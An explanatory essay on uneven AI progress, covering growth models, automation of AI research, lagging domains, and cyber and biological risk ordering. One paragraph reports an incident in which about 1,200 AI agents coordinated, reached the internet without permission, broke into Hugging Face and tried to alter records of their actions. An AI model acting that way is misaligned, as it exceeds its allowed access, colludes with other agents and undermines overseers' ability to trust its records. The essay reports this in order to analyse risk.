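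Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound on the gap between machines and people in American business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Their model also assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines take over both at the same pace. It therefore can't represent a world in which AI automates AI research ten years before it automates nursing, as many people in AI companies expect.

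*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other (2026)* attributes the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI companies' dramatic ones largely to weak links. Much of the disagreement may be about which tasks AI will take over first, since a weak link in the economy isn't necessarily one in AI research.

### When investment responds to AI

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy always invests 20% of its output. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy, instead lets investment respond to what AI can do. It has three parts:

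1. Money pays for chips, data centres and research, which together produce effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better software.
2. More effective compute in training lets AI do a larger share of tasks. More of it for running models supplies more digital workers for each of those tasks.
3. People, digital workers and capital produce output, and some of that output pays for more AI.

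In the model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest to give people the most valuable consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner can see the future, so it may invest heavily in AI long before AI earns much. Growth can accelerate because higher output allows more investment, which raises output again. Scarce energy, the cost of building factories quickly, and tasks that AI can't yet do all limit this acceleration.

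*GATE* is a tool for comparing scenarios, so its results depend on the settings a user chooses. One setting determines whether people whose work AI takes over move smoothly to other tasks or leave the workforce for good. In the earlier example, output is 1.56 if they move and 1.25 if they leave. Real economies would fall between these extremes, and the difference in output gives a rough idea of how much retraining is worth.

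*GATE* explains little about why some abilities lag. It measures progress in AI software along a single dimension and leaves out the supply of data. It therefore treats a task that needs more computing the same way as a task that needs ten years of patient records, and a large enough data centre would eventually be able to do both. This probably makes its automation too smooth and too fast. *GATE* also leaves out technological progress outside AI, including the value of a new medicine or battery that AI helps to discover, which makes its growth too slow.

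### Linked progress in software and hardware

A feedback loop that is weak in one domain can become strong when AI also improves a second. Suppose AI does all the research on both AI software and chips. If doubling total research improved software efficiency by 0.8 doublings and left chips unchanged, the AI workforce would grow by a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. That is less than double, so each further doubling of research would take longer than the last, and progress would slow. If the same research also improved chips by 0.4 doublings, the workforce would grow by a factor of 2^1.2 ≈ 2.3, and progress would accelerate.

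This example assumes that AI can do every task. Davidson and colleagues studied the harder case, in which some tasks resist automation. According to Chan and colleagues, they found that an intelligence explosion is still possible in principle if AI automates both software and hardware research quickly enough. In that scenario, people do a shrinking share of the work in both fields, and each field's gains help the other.

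No one yet knows how fast "quickly enough" is in practice. The two loops run at very different speeds, so progress that depended on both might speed up, slow down for a couple of years as software ideas ran out, and speed up again when better chips arrived.

### Coding first, research taste later

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models uneven progress within AI research. In its model, AI automates coding first and research taste later. Between the two stages, AI can write and run any experiment, but people still make many of the decisions about which experiments to run. After the second stage, AI can do AI research without people, and progress can speed up much more.

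The forecasts depend heavily on the length of the gap between those stages. Suppose that, when AI finishes automating coding, its research taste still needs improvements that would have taken four years at the old pace. If automated coding doubles the pace of research, the gap lasts two years. If experiments still have to wait for chips and the pace rises by only a quarter, the gap lasts a little over three years. The gap is shorter if taste improves gradually and speeds up research along the way. For example, if research runs at twice the old pace for the first half of the improvements and four times the old pace for the second half, the gap lasts 18 months.

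In this example, a forecaster who correctly predicted when coding would be automated could still be wrong by almost two years about when research would be. If the methods that work for coding didn't improve taste, the gap could be much longer than any of these figures.

The two stages could also overlap. OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the code for serving models, so some coding may remain difficult after AI becomes good at choosing certain kinds of experiment.

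A staged model still seems more useful here than one that treats AI research as a single ability, because it shows which measurement would change the forecast most. Forecasters should expect a long period in which AI speeds up research by a limited amount if models' coding keeps improving but their taste does not, and a much shorter one if taste improves noticeably with each release while coding improves at its usual rate.

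### Would faster AI research lift the lagging domains?

AI's lead over people will stay limited to some domains only if faster AI research fails to improve what AI does badly. Even if skill in one domain doesn't carry over to others, that research might lead to better ways to train the weak abilities.

Optimists can point out that many weaknesses seem to come from the way models learn. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while developers train self-driving systems on far more driving than anyone could do in a lifetime. A learning method that needed as little practice as the teenager would help with driving, robotics and unfamiliar office work. AI research could plausibly produce such a method, since much of it consists of writing code and training models. Some weaknesses, such as miscounting objects in a picture, don't involve a shortage of data.

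Sceptics reply that new methods still need something to learn from. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in biology, unlike progress in mathematics and coding, may have to rely on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive than an automatic check.

Both arguments can be partly right, because the gains from more data and better learning methods multiply. Suppose a robotics company collects 50% more experience from its robots every year. If better methods also double what a model learns from each hour of experience every year, the company's effective supply of experience triples annually. Faster AI research would then help a lot, even if the company built robots no faster than before.

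No method can find information that the data don't contain. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000, about 90% of trials with 1,000 patients will include no case of it. A model that had learned enough chemistry from other sources might predict the reaction anyway, but doctors would want evidence from patients before relying on the prediction.

Progress is also limited by how long some experiments take. A study of whether a drug prevents dementia over five years takes five years, and running a hundred studies at once doesn't make any of them shorter. AI could still help by choosing better drugs to test. If one candidate in ten works, a company that tests them one at a time needs about 50 years to find one that does. If AI raises the success rate to one in three, the company needs about 15. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the speedup AI brought to mathematics.

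Robotics is somewhere between mathematics and medicine. Thousands of robots can practise at once and share what they learn, and computers can simulate millions more. But someone has to build the real robots, and practice in a simulation helps only as far as the simulation matches the world. A robot that has learned to fold simulated shirts may struggle with a real one that is damp.

According to Chan and colleagues, even AI that was better than people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. This is even more likely for AI that is ahead in only a few domains, since it can't help with many of the steps that cause the delays.

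Researchers could make the dispute more concrete by measuring how much real-world experience successive models need to learn the same skill. For example, they could give each new model recordings from a kind of robot it had never seen, and count the hours of recordings it needed to control the robot reliably. If that number halved every few months as AI research sped up, the lagging domains would probably catch up soon. If it hardly changed, progress in those domains would depend mainly on the supply of data. METR's figure for self-driving, a doubling every 20 months, is closer to the second case, but it comes from before AI research sped up.

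### Does a narrow lead give society time?

Chan and colleagues mention narrow superiority as a reason an intelligence explosion might have less severe effects. AI could become superhuman in domains such as cyber and mathematics long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Governments would see dramatic evidence of what AI can do while people still controlled most of the economy. An AI that could break into any network but couldn't run a business or repair a power line would also still depend on people.

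*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. A hospital needs doctors, drugs, electricity and patient records. Making the records system ten times as good barely increases the number of patients the hospital can treat, because everything else stays the same. But an attacker who disables the records system can bring much of the hospital to a halt. AI therefore has to be good at many things to deliver most of its benefits, while skill in one domain may be enough to do great damage.

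This asymmetry has a limit, because many harmful projects can also fail at a single step. Criminals who can break into a bank still need to move the money without anyone tracing it, and they may get stuck if AI is poor at the later steps. How much a narrow lead protects people depends on whether attackers need the abilities that AI lacks.

What follows also depends on which domains AI surpasses people in first. A lead in mathematics alone could last for years without threatening anyone, but a lead in AI research could soon broaden, because researchers would use it to work on AI's remaining weaknesses. Society could then have little time to prepare. This is why the sceptics' argument about data matters for safety. If the lagging domains do need years of real-world experience, the lead will stay narrow for longer.

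Strong cyber skills could weaken people's control over AI even if its other abilities lagged. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of cyber tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. They did not surpass people at everything, but they were good enough at this one kind of work to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

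States could face a similar problem with one another. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might turn a modest lead into a decisive one in a domain such as cyberspace, which could tempt its rivals to strike first. They also note that progress in domains that favour defence could make the world more stable. How dangerous a narrow lead is therefore depends heavily on the order in which abilities arrive.

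### The order in which threats and defences arrive

Viruses and vaccines show why the order matters. AI could speed up the design of both, but Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads without help, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Suppose designing a vaccine takes two months, and testing, producing and distributing it takes another ten. If AI cut the design time to a single day, the vaccine would arrive about two months sooner, which would save lives, but people would still wait about ten months for it.

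Uneven AI progress could increase or reduce risk, depending on which abilities arrive first. A model that is useful for dangerous biological work might arrive before developers have good safeguards against its misuse, and long before robots can build vaccine factories. If AI instead became good at detecting outbreaks or running vaccine production first, society would be better prepared when the dangerous abilities arrived.

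People can influence the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries or companies could coordinate to slow down or stop developing certain capabilities. Society can also prepare some defences before it knows what the threat will be, for example by storing protective equipment or keeping spare factory capacity. These defences take years to prepare, and AI that works only on computers helps little with them, so any time gained while AI leads in only some domains is most useful for starting them early.

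Cybersecurity looks more balanced, because attack and defence are both digital. Chan and colleagues say that threats and countermeasures could both advance as fast as AI does. Software companies fixed a large number of flaws in the autumn of 2026, which fits this view. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the program, and the company can look first.

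But some digital work is easier to automate than the rest. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI much more freely than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the reasoning. An attacker's program either gets in or doesn't, and automated systems work well with such a clear signal. A defender has no such signal, since a quiet week may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a defensive change that goes wrong can shut down the company it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive change and take responsibility for it.

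The difference between checkable and uncheckable work helps explain why AI is better at mathematics than at strategy. It also gives attackers an advantage, even if both sides have the same model.

Faster searching also makes small gaps in a defence more dangerous. Imagine a company with 1,000 computers that has installed the latest fixes on all but five. An attacker with time to examine 50 of them at random has about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five, while an attacker whose agents can examine all 1,000 will find every one. The company goes from fairly safe to unsafe without changing anything. It could run the same search first and fix the five computers before anyone else found them, but only if its staff could install the fixes without breaking something important.

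Defence remains slow at that last step. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services. Chismon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make such agents safe enough to act on their own, and he recommends starting with low-risk work such as summarising threat reports. In its guidance, the NCSC asks defenders to consider how far an automated action reaches, how predictable it is and whether they can reverse it. By that standard, a company could let an agent disconnect a laptop for an hour long before it let one rewrite the rules that protect the whole network.
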